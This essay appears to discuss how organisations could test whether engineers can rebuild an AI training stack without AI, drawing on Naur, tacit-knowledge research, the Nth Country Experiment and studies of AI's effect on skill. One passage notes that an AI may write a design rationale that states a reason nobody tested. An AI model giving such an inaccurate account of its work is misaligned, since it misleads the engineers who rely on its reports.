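Being able to change a program is central to the best-known argument that documents can't replace the people who wrote it. Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, held that the main product of programming is knowledge in the programmers' heads, and that the program text is secondary. He called this knowledge a "theory", in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. People have a theory of something if they can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. The argument goes roughly as follows:

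1. Every program in use needs changes, and to make them well a programmer must see how a new demand resembles what the program already does.
2. A programmer with the theory can do three things that go beyond the documents: explain how each part of the program relates to the outside world, justify why each part is as it is, and respond well to demands for change.
3. These abilities depend on recognising similarities, and nobody can reduce that to rules, any more than they can for faces, tunes or the taste of wine.
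4. So no document can contain the theory, and newcomers acquire it only by working closely with people who have it.
5. So once those people have gone, re-establishing the theory from documents alone is "strictly impossible".

Premise 1 is hard to dispute for software in use. It matters less in a rebuild test unless the organisers ask for a change, because the team can stop once it meets the targets.

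The evidence for premise 2 comes from two cases in practice. In one, a second group set out to extend another group's working compiler to a slightly larger language on a different computer. The second group received the annotated source, written design discussions and personal advice. In several major instances, it still proposed additions that ignored facilities the compiler already had and the documentation covered at length. The original programmers saw the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions. About ten years later, after other people had taken over the new compiler without the original programmers' advice, the original structure was still visible, but later additions had made it ineffective.

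The other case was a 200,000-line system that monitored factories. The programmers who installed and repaired it had worked on it for years. They relied on what they knew and the annotated source code, and couldn't think of any other document that would help them. Customers' programmers had documentation and full guidance, but they regularly ran into problems that the experienced group solved easily.

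Both cases show that good documents often aren't enough in practice, but not that the missing knowledge was impossible to write down. In the compiler case, somebody had written it down, and the readers failed to apply it. In the other case, the experienced group also had years more practice, which could explain the difference even if all the relevant knowledge can be expressed. Neither case is a controlled experiment, the kind of evidence Naur criticised advocates of programming methods for lacking.

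Premise 3 is the weakest. Software now recognises faces very well, and engineers can copy it between computers as a file, so this kind of recognition can exist outside a human head. A person couldn't learn to recognise faces by reading that file. But even if premise 3 is limited to people, step 4 doesn't follow from it alone, because a document can give its reader a theory without containing one. People learn to recognise similarities from worked examples in books, and an engineer who has written other kernels already has much of the necessary judgement.

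Naur ruled out getting a program's original theory back, but a rebuild test doesn't require that. He allowed that reviving a program might succeed, at a high cost and with a different theory. He recommended instead throwing away the old text and letting a new team solve the problem afresh, which is close to a rebuild test. He thought this was more likely to produce a viable program and would cost no more. His argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that people could repair an old training stack from its documents than to doubt that they could write a new one. It also gives some reason to think that documents could slow the eight engineers down, if they keep trying to reconcile their own design with an explanation of somebody else's.

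### When no person ever held the theory

The second group working on the compiler could ask the people who wrote it. AI wrote most of the eight engineers' original, so there may be nobody to ask, even outside the test. If people merged that code without understanding it, as Wheeler warns they can, then no human ever had a theory of parts of the original, and the documents can't be a record of one.

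A design rationale is harder to interpret when an AI wrote it. A human engineer who writes that she chose a tile of 128 rows because 256 didn't fit is usually reporting something that happened, though people also invent reasons afterwards. An AI may write the same sentence from the finished code, even if 256 was never tried. The team can test the stated reason by changing the tile size and running the kernel. This works well for claims about speed and memory, but poorly for a claim such as "this layout will make later changes easier".

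Coding agents are a partial counterexample to the view that text can't preserve the understanding needed to maintain a program. The agents that wrote the Claude C compiler started each session with no memory of earlier ones and picked up the work from the files. But the compiler broke often, as one would expect if each new agent patched it without understanding its design. Wheeler reports a similar pattern in AI-written changes across thousands of repositories. Those changes removed more superficial faults than they added, but they introduced more runtime bugs than they fixed, and nearly twice as many security problems. Wheeler takes this as a sign that nobody held the theory of the program. Human programmers also add bugs, so the inference needs a comparison with human-written changes.

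### How accurate AI-written documents are

*The Code of Theseus* (Sas, Mitrović and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three freely downloadable language models write design documents for 1,000 open-source repositories. Each model wrote three documents per repository: a statement of what the software is for, a list of requirements, and an architecture document describing the parts and how they connect. The models worked from the project's general files and a map of which parts depend on which, without the full source code. Another model, GPT-6 Luna, checked the documents against the same material and rated them from 1 to 5. A major defect normally capped the rating at 3.

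| What the judge rated | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.5 | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 4.14 | 3.96 | 3.92 |
| Internal consistency | 4.31 | 3.84 | 3.60 |
| Correctness | 3.02 | 2.42 | 2.11 |
| Usefulness | 3.02 | 2.51 | 2.25 |
| Requirements on what the software does | 3.75 | 3.32 | 2.88 |
| Requirements on speed, security and other qualities | 2.52 | 2.12 | 1.77 |

The documents were much better written than they were correct. This could mislead the eight engineers, since people tend to take clear writing as a sign that the author knows the subject. The lowest ratings were for requirements on qualities such as speed, which is most of what makes the attention kernel hard. Gemma's architecture documents got higher ratings overall than GPT-OSS's, even though their median length of 786 words was less than half that of GPT-OSS's.

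No person checked these ratings, and the paper uses them only for comparison. The judge gave similar ratings on three runs, but that doesn't show the ratings were accurate. The setting also probably makes AI documentation look worse than it needs to be. The models were fairly small and had to reconstruct a design from an outline, whereas an agent that documents its own work as it goes can draw on the code, the failed attempts and the test results.

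Sas and colleagues describe CIAO, a tool that uses AI to write architecture documents from a repository's source code. Reviewers found its documents for 22 small repositories useful, and most of the reviewers were researchers who had contributed to the software. They already understood the programs, so they were well placed to spot mistakes, but their approval doesn't show that a newcomer could learn a program from the same documents.

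There is less evidence on how AI's work affects people's understanding. Wheeler cites a controlled experiment by Sankaranarayanan (2026) in which AI-generated code reduced people's comprehension while the usual measures of output still looked good. A further intervention protected comprehension. The experiment concerned code an AI had written for people, so the result may not apply to someone studying an AI-written manual, who is at least trying to learn.

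The organisers could measure the accuracy of their own documents by drawing 50 checkable statements at random, such as "this function accepts row widths up to 256", and testing each one on the original system, which they still have. If 10 were false, the error rate for the whole set would probably be between 11% and 33%. That estimate is rough, but the organisers could tell from it whether the documents would help the team or mislead it.

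### Twenty-nine libraries rebuilt from their documents

Sas and colleagues also tested whether such documents help a coding agent rebuild the software. The agent had to write 29 small Python libraries from scratch. In every run, it received 30% of the tests and a list of the modules (source files), classes and functions that the tests would call. The other 70% of the tests stayed hidden for grading.

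One condition added only the statement of intent to what the agent received. The other also added the requirements and architecture documents. The documents came from Gemma and Qwen3.5. The agent made three attempts at each combination, which gave 340 valid runs.

The extra documents made little difference to whether the libraries worked. The agent passed 33.7% of the hidden tests with the intent alone and 35.8% when it also had all the extra documents. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 1.6 percentage points to a gain of 5.8, so the documents may have had no effect.

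They did affect how the agent divided the code into modules. If $A$ is the set of modules the agent created, $R$ the set in the original library and $C$ the set already named in the list it was given, then

$$p = \frac{|(A \cap R) \setminus C|}{|A \setminus C|}, \qquad r = \frac{|(A \cap R) \setminus C|}{|R \setminus C|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p+r}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the agent's other modules that match the original, and $r$ is the share of the original's other modules that the agent recreated. Suppose the original has ten modules that aren't on the list and the agent creates eight, six of which match. Then $p$ is 0.75, $r$ is 0.6 and $F_1$ is 0.67. With the extra documents, the average $F_1$ rose from 0.54 to 0.63, and $F_1$ rose in 17 of the 24 libraries where the researchers could calculate it. Most of the gain came from $r$, which rose from 0.51 to 0.63. The gain was 0.08 with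 Gemma's short documents and 0.12 with Qwen's longer ones, a difference that chance could easily explain.

So the documents showed how somebody had organised the original, but did little or nothing to make the copy work. The eight engineers must meet a loss target and a speed target, and get no credit if their system resembles the original. On this evidence, giving them an architecture document of this kind would not make the test much easier.

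However, both groups had the intent statement, which was also written by an AI, so the experiment measures the effect of additional documentation rather than the effect of having any. The agent may also have been too limited to benefit. It used all of its 1,000 permitted steps in 69% of runs and passed only about half of the tests it could see. Stronger models have done far more with documents alone. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, two of eight models passed all thirteen tasks that required building an engine from a specification and three worked examples, though one of the thirteen was the flawed fluid-flow task.

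People might gain more or less from the same documents than the agent did. An agent may remember a public library from its training, as one of the models that rebuilt deleted modules evidently did. Sas and colleagues point out that both conditions share this advantage, so it cancels out of the comparison. But it could still hide a benefit of the documents, because a builder who remembers a library has less use for a description of it, and the eight engineers have no such memory of their original.

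The agent could also see all 4,800 tokens of its instructions from the start. People skim, forget and look things up only when they think they need to, and the second compiler group failed to use facilities that its documents covered at length. But eight people working together for weeks can argue about an unclear page, test a claim and remember the result. None of the 29 libraries was a GPU kernel, and the hidden tests checked the code's behaviour, not its speed.

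### Three physicists and the public literature

The Nth Country Experiment, which began at the American weapons laboratory in Livermore in the spring of 1964, resembles a documentation-permitted test. According to declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2025), the laboratory asked physicists with recent doctorates to produce a credible design for a nuclear weapon from public sources alone. Two started, a third joined in 1965, and one of the original pair left in 1966. The laboratory had planned for one year, but the work took about three.

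The physicists could read only open literature and had to conscientiously avoid classified material, though they also had computers and unclassified technical support. They could communicate with the monitoring committee only in writing, because a raised eyebrow from someone who knew the answer might have told them whether they were on the right track. Their report covered what they had known beforehand and possible leaks they had noticed at the laboratory and in print.

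Organisers of a rebuild test could copy all of this. They know how the original works, so a casual conversation with them could help the engineers as much as a page of rationale. If the engineers put every question in writing, the organisers would at least have a record of what they revealed.

The laboratory considered the experiment a success, but people disagree about what it showed. *No Experience Necessary* (Stober, 2003) concluded that three postdoctoral researchers with no nuclear knowledge could design a working bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein objected in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012) that they hadn't built one in any sense of the word. Both descriptions are accurate, and the dispute is about how much of the task a paper design represents. A rebuild test avoids this problem because the team has to train a model and serve it.

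It still raises the question of who took part. Someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have succeeded. James Frank, who edited the laboratory's report, suggested not, because the three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and the laboratory had looked for people who could do independent research. The three also knew from the start that a solution existed, which they counted as an advantage over the wartime scientists. The eight engineers will have that advantage too.

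The experiment's documents would rank below an interface reference, because they covered the general field rather than a particular design that somebody had withheld. Government reviewers removed the bibliography and every discussion of the sources before releasing the report, so outsiders can't tell whether the physicists worked the design out or found most of it in print. Anyone who runs a documentation-permitted test should publish the list of documents so that readers can judge how much of the result came from them.

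### What stays out of writing

Frank also remarked that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would find it much harder to pass on understanding. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) developed this idea in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They argued that weapons development depends crucially on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people hold from practice and have not written down. In their view, if designers stopped working and trained no successors, the weapons would be "uninvented" in an important though qualified sense, and anyone who wanted them again would partly have to reinvent them.

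Mackenzie and Spinardi's main evidence, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, is that countries with good written information still took a long time to build a bomb. The Soviet Union had first-rate physicists and a detailed description of the American design from a spy, but it still needed four years, slightly longer than the original project. As they acknowledge, the Soviet Union was also building an industry from scratch in a country devastated by war, so the comparison isn't clean. They also concede that people willing to take short cuts might produce something crude fairly quickly.

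The Nth Country Experiment counts against the strongest form of this view, that outsiders can't produce even a credible design without joining people who have made one. It doesn't refute the view in general, because it stopped at a design and its physicists had years of training from other physicists.

Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, takes a position in between. He thinks a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a project, but will cause more early failures, raise the cost and delay the result. For example, the inventors of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, published many papers about it at Berkeley, but builders elsewhere often failed until they hired someone who had worked on one. He also notes that what counts as tacit changes over time. PCR, a method for copying DNA, once needed a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory,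 but laboratories could later buy a machine to do it.

Kernel writing has moved somewhat in the same direction. A language like Triton handles many decisions about memory and timing that engineers once had to learn by trial and error, so a team that may run it needs less of that know-how. The know-how it still needs is mostly a sense of which fault produces which symptom. If lacking it slows a team more than it prevents success, as Dennis suggests, a two-week deadline could fail a team that would have finished in five weeks, so organisers should record hours as well as the final result. They should also think hardest about the incident log, because it is the closest thing in a company's files to a written record of what its engineers, or its agents, learned from their mistakes.

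## Search tools, prior learning and how experiments keep AI out

An engineer whose attention kernel returns "not a number" will probably search for the symptom and open whatever comes up, rather than read an incident log from the beginning. Search is the hardest material to classify because AI can contribute to the order of the results, the summary above them and the text of the linked pages.

### What a results page contains

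Older search engines order pages by the words they share with the query. A simple version gives page $d$ this score for query $q$:

$$\text{score}(q,d) = \sum_{t \in q} f(t,d)\,\log\frac{N}{n_t}$$

Here $f(t,d)$ is the number of times the word $t$ appears on the page, $N$ is the number of pages in the index, and $n_t$ is the number of pages that contain $t$, so rare words count for more. Newer engines add trained models, which typically turn the query and each page into lists of numbers and rank pages higher the closer their lists are to the query's. Google has used machine learning in its ranking since 2015 and a language model since 2019, so people were using AI-ordered search well before they had chatbots.

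Suppose the engineer searches for "loss becomes NaN when padding comes first", and the only useful page is called "Softmax on fully masked rows". Keyword search could easily miss the page because the two phrases share no words, but a trained model would probably find it. Learned ranking therefore does some of the matching that a reader of the printed answer book has to do herself.

Hardly anyone would say that a programmer who used Google in 2020 had AI help, but the definition of live help, taken literally, covers search results ranked by a trained model. Organisers can permit such ranking under the narrower definition of AI as a model that generates code or prose, since a ranking model generates neither.

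AI summaries in search results are easier to classify, because all three versions of the test should exclude them. Google began showing them to everyone in the United States in May 2024. But even without the summaries, the search results may include an article that an AI wrote last month or a forum answer that somebody copied from a chatbot. To use invented numbers, if one page in ten is AI-written and each of the eight engineers opens 30 pages a day, the team reads about 24 AI-written pages a day.

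The documentation-permitted version allows AI-written pages, provided nobody wrote them for the test. These pages cause the most trouble in the tool-permitted version, where the team needs current help pages for the software it runs but may not read AI-written ones. An engineer can't tell which pages are AI-written before she opens them, and often can't tell afterwards. Filtering search results by date doesn't solve this, because a site's owner can have an AI rewrite an old page and leave the old date on it. A keyword search of a frozen copy of older pages would return fewer AI-written pages, but it would find nothing about newer tools.

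### The internet without AI

Researchers who study whether AI helps people face the same problem, because they need a comparison group that doesn't use AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the research organisation Active Site ran from June to August 2025. During 39 four-hour sessions, 76 of the 153 participants could use the internet but not AI.

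These participants worked on laptops and phones that the study supplied. Firewalls on the devices and the network blocked every AI tool the researchers knew of, including AI summaries in search engines. Participants could read forums and social media but couldn't post, comment or vote, and they had no email, messaging or chat rooms. These limits were meant to stop outside help in general, but they also blocked one route to live AI help, since anyone who answers a forum question may be pasting from a chatbot. The researchers also barred participants from studying the subject between sessions, kept the two groups in separate rooms and logged computer use with monitoring software.

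In a survey at the end, 65 of the 76 said they had never used AI during the study. Two said they had used it once, two said occasionally, and the other seven didn't answer. Leaving out the four who admitted using it didn't change any of the trial's conclusions. Four is probably an undercount, because people who break a rule have a reason to hide it. If all seven who didn't answer had used AI, the total would be 11.

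These controls restricted AI tools, but participants could still open any ordinary website, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The firewalls would not have blocked an AI-written article or a video with an AI-written script.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI capabilities. An appendix gives preliminary advice on experiments with human participants, based on interviews with people who have run them. Researchers may define a control group as having "2023 level online resources", a phrase the appendix takes from Anthropic. But the appendix warns that people in the control group may get AI's help without looking for it, because search engines now include more AI and more online content comes from AI. It suggests that researchers consider restricting certain search engines or websites, or find another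 workaround.

The 2023 phrase describes a goal but not how researchers would reach it. Even an exact copy of the web from that year would contain some AI-written pages, because ChatGPT was available throughout 2023.

McCaslin and colleagues also describe leaks that no firewall can stop. People in a control group can use commercial AI after hours, and those who know each other may pass on what they have learned. Bonuses for good performance give them a reason to do both. The eight engineers work together and go home every evening, so organisers should expect these problems.

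### What METR meant by "AI disallowed"

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, used looser rules in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task.

On "AI disallowed" tasks, developers could not use generative AI, and they could use autocomplete only if it didn't run on a language model. They could use search engines, although the researchers noted that these sometimes use AI. Allowing search suits an experiment about ordinary work, since most programmers search the web whether or not they use a coding assistant. But the same rules would let a rebuild team read an unlimited number of AI summaries in search results.

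The developers worked on their own computers and recorded their screens. Some used a separate editor for the AI-disallowed tasks to avoid turning on an AI feature by accident. The researchers labelled 54 recordings of AI-disallowed tasks and found AI use in 3, at least one of which looked accidental. With so few recordings, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 15%. The researchers also dropped one developer for widespread cheating.

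A few breaches do limited damage in an experiment like this. If a share $c$ of the no-AI tasks secretly gets the full benefit of AI, and the true average effect of AI is $\Delta$, then

$$\text{measured effect} = (1-c)\,\Delta$$

so a breach rate of 6% makes the effect look 6% smaller than it is. A rebuild test has no large average to absorb the error. If each of the eight engineers did ten tasks, the same rate would mean about five breaches, and any one of them could have supplied the line that made the kernel work. Controls that are good enough for a trial may therefore be too weak for a rebuild.

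### Who would volunteer

When METR repeated the study, it had trouble finding people who would work without AI. The new experiment began in August 2025, and METR (2026) reports data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without it. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, and another finished none of the tasks on which AI was disallowed.

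METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part, but it thinks the main cause was that developers now expect more from AI. It concluded that the new data did not reliably measure how much AI speeds developers up, and that the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimate.

A rebuild test has a fixed task, so nobody can withhold the hard parts, but engineers can still decline to join. The volunteers will probably be people who don't mind working by hand, often because they have kept in practice. Suppose 60 of a company's 200 engineers would volunteer. Half of those 60 could write the attention kernel unaided, compared with a fifth of the other 140. Testing only the volunteers would give an estimate of 50% for the whole company, when the true figure is 29%.

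Organisers who want results that apply to the whole company could choose participants by lot, make the test part of the job and report how many people refused. But engineers who don't want to take part may not try very hard. METR suggests shorter, more intense experiments, possibly with higher pay. Higher pay would attract more people, but it would also give them more reason to cheat if it depended on passing.

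A rebuild also needs a rule for people who drop out. In their main analysis, Hong and colleagues counted the 25 participants who left early or missed too many sessions as not having completed the work. Organisers of a rebuild could likewise record an engineer who gives up as part of the result, rather than replace her with someone more motivated.

### When people ignore the ban

Shen and Tamkin (2026) found in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* that a written ban on AI can achieve little. They had programmers complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library new to all of them. Half had an AI assistant, and the rest had only web search and written instructions.

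In the first pilot study, 35% of the no-AI group used AI anyway. The researchers made the instructions more explicit for the second pilot, but about 25% still used it. They detected this from the coding platform's logs, which recorded when someone copied the instructions or pasted in code. They then switched to another recruitment platform where they could record participants' screens, and the recordings from two further pilots showed no AI use in the no-AI group. For the main study of 52 people, they watched every recording except one that was unavailable.

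The new platform also brought different participants, so screen recording may not account for all of the improvement. These participants were strangers paid a flat $150 for about an hour of work. Engineers whose colleagues will read the results would probably cheat less, unless their employer badly wants a passing result.

### Whether an AI-taught engineer is unassisted

A screen recording can't show where an engineer learned what she knows. If an AI tutor explained the running maximum to her two years ago, she still benefits from that help during the experiment.

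There is a good case for calling an engineer who learned from an AI tutor unassisted. She can apply what she learned to a fault the tutor never mentioned, and would still have that knowledge if every model stopped working. Similarly, a pilot who trained in a simulator still flies the aeroplane herself. Excluding AI-taught engineers would also remove much of the workforce that a company would have to rely on in an emergency, leaving an older and less typical team.

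The case against depends on what the organisers want to find out. If they want to know whether people could manage without AI for decades, her success shows only that people whom AI has already taught can do the work. Somebody would have to teach her successors, and someone who writes good kernels may not be able to explain them well. If the company distrusts its models, the worry is that an AI tutor could have taught her a wrong rule for summing derivatives, which would put a fault into her code without changing any of the files that the organisers checked.

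An AI tutor can also end up supplying the answer, for example when an engineer has it drill her before the test on the stack she will have to rebuild. Keeping the task secret prevents most of this, although a company's own engineers may guess which system it will be.

It seems reasonable to treat general education as the engineer's own and to count AI coaching on the withheld system as help. Most cases will be easy to classify. The hardest will involve an engineer who used AI every day to maintain the original, because she learned general methods and this system's details from the same conversations. To address the question about decades, organisers could add two newcomers to the team and have the other engineers teach them without AI. This would slow the test, but it would at least cover the part of the problem that experienced engineers can't represent.

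### Whether using AI leaves people more or less able

Engineers may also have lost skills by using AI, which would make the test harder for them. After the tasks, Shen and Tamkin gave both groups a quiz on Trio, which they took without AI. According to Anthropic's summary, the people who had used AI during the tasks averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on debugging questions. A likely reason is that the people without AI had more practice with errors. Their median was three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the people with AI. This result is discouraging because debugging will be a large part of the eight engineers' work.

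Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. The seven people who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%, the four who had it write all their code averaged 39%, and the four who repeatedly relied on it to find or check for faults averaged 24%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own way of working, so the better scorers may simply have been more interested. They also took the quiz straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what people would remember a year later.

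Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews experiments that point in both directions:

- In a trial with about a thousand high-school students, a chatbot raised scores on maths practice by 48%, but the students then scored 17% lower than the control group on an exam without it. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of solutions showed no detectable loss.
- In a trial with 120 people, those with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.
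- In a supervised trial with 211 people, access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. The gains were concentrated among people who asked for explanations. Those who had the assistant generate text lost their gains once it was gone.
- In a trial with 968 people, participants practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by nearly a full standard deviation on most measures.

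The pattern suggests that people learn when they do the thinking and the AI explains or criticises, but not when the AI does the thinking. Fan calls this a strong candidate explanation but says it isn't yet established, because the trials randomly assigned people's tools but not how much thinking they did. She also cautions that the evidence doesn't support claims about whole populations.

Most of this research is about people learning something new. An engineer who wrote kernels by hand for ten years before using AI risks losing a skill she already has. Becker and colleagues raise the possibility that developers' unaided skills may fade as they use AI tools more, but they didn't measure it. They point out that this would make AI look more useful than it is, because developers would become slower at working without it.

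Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) compares cohorts of programmers and finds a real difference in how they practise, consistent with AI-assisted practice. Its tests show that neither existing skill nor established users taking up AI fully explains the difference, but they don't show that AI caused it.

An engineer who used AI as a tutor may start the rebuild more skilled than she would otherwise have been, while one who has handed it whole tasks for two years will probably start less skilled. Handing over whole tasks is likely to be common at companies where AI writes most of the code. To check for lost skill, organisers could give each engineer an afternoon before the rebuild to find a planted fault in a small tensor library without AI, then repeat the exercise with a different fault after a few weeks of unaided practice. A quick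 improvement would suggest that the skill had faded but was still there. Without a measurement like this, nobody could tell whether a team failed because the system was hard to rebuild or because its members were out of practice.

### Controls that a rebuild test could copy

| Control | Where it comes from | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A written ban on AI | Shen and Tamkin's pilots; Becker and colleagues | Anyone who ignores it |
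| Supplied machines that block AI tools and search summaries | Hong and colleagues | Tools not on the list, AI-written pages, private phones |
| No posting, email or messaging | Hong and colleagues | Old forum answers that came from a chatbot |
| No study between sessions | Hong and colleagues | Whatever people do at home |
| Screen recordings | Shen and Tamkin; Becker and colleagues | A second device, or a conversation in the corridor |
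| A survey at the end | Hong and colleagues | People who lie or don't answer |
| Counting dropouts as part of the result | Hong and colleagues | People who never volunteered |
| A record of what each person knew beforehand | The Nth Country Experiment | What people have forgotten learning, or where they learned it |

Blocks and recordings work best together, because a block stops casual AI use and a recording can catch some of what gets past it. None of these controls deals with AI-written pages, so a test that excludes such pages still needs a fixed collection of documents. Organisers should also publish the breaches they find, as McCaslin and colleagues recommend, because otherwise a reader who sees no reported breaches can't tell whether anyone checked for them.

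Eight people working 40-hour weeks for two weeks would produce 640 hours of video to review. The note-taking tool that METR gave its labellers played recordings at five times normal speed by default, so one pass would take 128 hours. Reviewers could save time by starting with the moments when somebody pasted in a block of code, but they would still miss people who copy by hand. In Shen and Tamkin's main study, nine of the people who were allowed AI pasted its code directly, and another nine typed it out themselves.

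## What a pass or a failure shows under each version

The right version of the test depends on what the company expects to lose. A company that wants to know whether it could cope with a month without its AI models would learn little from making eight engineers rebuild the stack on software from 2021, because during the outage its engineers would still be using the code and manuals that the models had written.

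| Situation | Version that fits | What a pass supports | What a failure supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI services are down, but everything they made is intact | Documentation-permitted | These engineers can rebuild from what AI left behind | They need live AI, better documents or more practice |
| The company has lost its AI-written documents or found them wrong | Tool-permitted | They can rebuild without those documents as long as the AI-made tools work | They may have depended on the documents, if a similar team passes with them |
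| The company distrusts all AI-made material | Strict | They can rebuild from materials that AI never touched | Not much by itself, since old tools or missing research could also explain it |
| The company distrusts its AI-made tools but has checked its AI-written documents | Human-made tools with AI-written documents | They can do without AI-made tools if they have good explanations | They may have depended on the tools, if a similar team passes with them |

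None of the three versions covers the combination in the last row. A manual is often easier to check than a compiler, so a company could reasonably keep the manuals a model wrote and throw out its compilers. The combination would also suit a company whose AI-made tools no longer run, perhaps because they target chips it can't buy. But AI-written manuals mostly describe current tools, and an older compiler may lack the features they mention.

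### Whether a strict pass covers the other versions

It would save a lot of money if one test could stand in for all of them. There is a simple argument that the strict version can:

1. A team under a looser version has everything that a strict team has, and more.
2. The hardware, the targets and the time limit are the same.
3. A team can ignore any extra material it doesn't want.
4. So a team that passes the strict version could work the same way under a looser version, and would pass that too.

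A team that passes without AI-made tools and documents would also pass with them, so a pass is most informative under the strict version. A failure is most informative under the documentation-permitted version, because a team that fails even with those tools and documents would have failed without them. A company could run the strict version first, stop if the team passed, and try a looser version only if it failed.

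Each premise can be false, though. Premise 1 is false if the looser team gets this month's compiler instead of the 2021 one. Most organisers would do this by default, but they can fix it by putting the old software on the looser team's machines as well.

Premise 2 fails if the cut-off date forces the strict team onto older chips, because skill at writing a fast kernel for one chip only partly carries over to the next. It also fails if the organisers adjust the speed target to suit the tools. Suppose they ask the strict team to serve 2,000 tokens a second and a team with modern compilers to serve 5,000. A team that reaches 2,400 with the old tools passes the strict version, but that result doesn't show whether it could reach 5,000 with the new ones.

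Premise 3 is doubtful because people have to read a document before they can decide to ignore it. If each of the eight engineers spends three minutes on each of 400 pages, the team spends 160 hours reading, a quarter of the working time in a two-week test. Bad documents can also lead readers to copy their flaws. Crilly and Cardoso (2017), in *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?*, describe experiments in which student designers worked on problems such as a spill-proof coffee cup. Some of the students saw pictures of existing designs with deliberate flaws, such as features that contradicted the brief, and tended to repeat those features even when told not to.

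This is decent evidence against premise 3, but it may not apply fully to a rebuild. The students worked alone and only had to produce ideas, so nothing exposed the flawed ones. An engineer who copies a wrong derivative rule, however, will see the loss go wrong. Crilly and Cardoso also point out that most of this research covers the early stages of designing physical products. In a rebuild, misleading documents would probably do the most damage to early decisions that are hard to reverse, such as how to divide the model between GPUs. A team might follow a bad layout for two weeks before it had enough working code to measure the speed.

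If a team passes under the strict version, a team working under a looser version will probably pass too, provided it has the same chips and targets and also has the old software. This isn't guaranteed, partly because of the documents and partly because the strict team may have been lucky.

### How much a pass should change anyone's mind

Many organisers will care less about the rebuilt system than about whether their engineers understand how such a system works. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* makes the general point that successful verification doesn't by itself establish human understanding. How much a pass says about understanding depends on how often people without it would also pass. Let $U$ mean that the team understands the system. By Bayes' rule,

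$$P(U \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid U)\,P(U)}{P(\text{pass} \mid U)\,P(U) + P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not } U)\,P(\text{not } U)}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that teams that understand the system pass 80% of the time and other teams pass 10%. An organiser who was 50% confident that a team understood the system should be $0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05)$, or about 89%, confident after the team passes.

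Now suppose that the team has step-by-step instructions. Of the teams that understand the system, 95% pass, but so do 70% of the others, because they can follow the steps. After a pass, the same organiser's confidence that the team understands the system should rise only to $0.475 / (0.475 + 0.35)$, or about 58%.

| | Without instructions | With step-by-step instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pass, before the test | 45% | 83% |
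| Belief in understanding after a pass | 89% | 58% |
| Belief in understanding after a failure | 18% | 14% |

Failing with instructions is slightly stronger evidence that someone doesn't understand the system than failing without them, since nearly everyone who does understand it would pass with instructions. But failures with instructions are much less common, so an organiser who provides instructions should expect to learn very little from the test.

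Most documentation-permitted tests would fall somewhere between these two columns. If the documents only list functions and their inputs, the pass rates might be close to those in the first column. The organisers can't know the rates exactly, but they can estimate the most important one, the pass rate of people who don't understand the system, by having a few competent outsiders attempt the test with the documents. If that rate is 30% instead of 10%, the organisers can be 73% confident, not 89%, that someone who passes without instructions understands the system.

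The conclusion also depends on the starting belief. Where AI writes most of the code, a starting belief of 20% might be more realistic than 50%. A pass would then raise it to 67% without instructions and to only 25% with them.

A follow-up task can recover most of the evidence of understanding that is lost when teams have instructions. After a team passes with instructions, the organisers could take the documents away and ask it to change the attention kernel. If 85% of the teams that understand the system can make the change and 15% of the others can, success raises the organisers' confidence that the team understands the system from 58% to 88%. This assumes that, among teams that don't understand the system, those that passed the rebuild are no better at making changes than those that failed. Some of them will be better, so the true figure is probably a little lower.

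The organisers could also question the team, using the grading scheme from the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose. For each important aspect of the design and the code, at least one person must be able to answer adequately. A serious gap in a central part is a failure, while a gap in a less critical part earns a conditional pass with a deadline to fix it. Under this scheme, a team that met both targets but couldn't explain how its inference server groups requests might get a conditional pass. Nobody would have to explain why the trained model gives a particular answer, since the scheme doesn't require contributors to know more about a model's internals than the rest of the field does.

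An organiser might also want to know whether the company could recover after losing all AI-made material. The same formula applies, with $U$ standing for "the company could recover". The pass rates would be different, because a team can recover a system by trial and error without understanding all of it.

### Running the versions side by side

To find out how much the AI-made material helped, organisers need to compare teams that had it with teams that didn't. They can't have one team try each version in turn, because the team would remember its first attempt. Anda, Sjøberg and Mockus (2009), in *Variability and Reproducibility in Software Engineering*, note that a team repeating an identical project would gain experience from one round to the next. Organisers could avoid some of this by giving the team a different system the second time, but then they couldn't separate the effect of the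 materials from the difficulty of the system.

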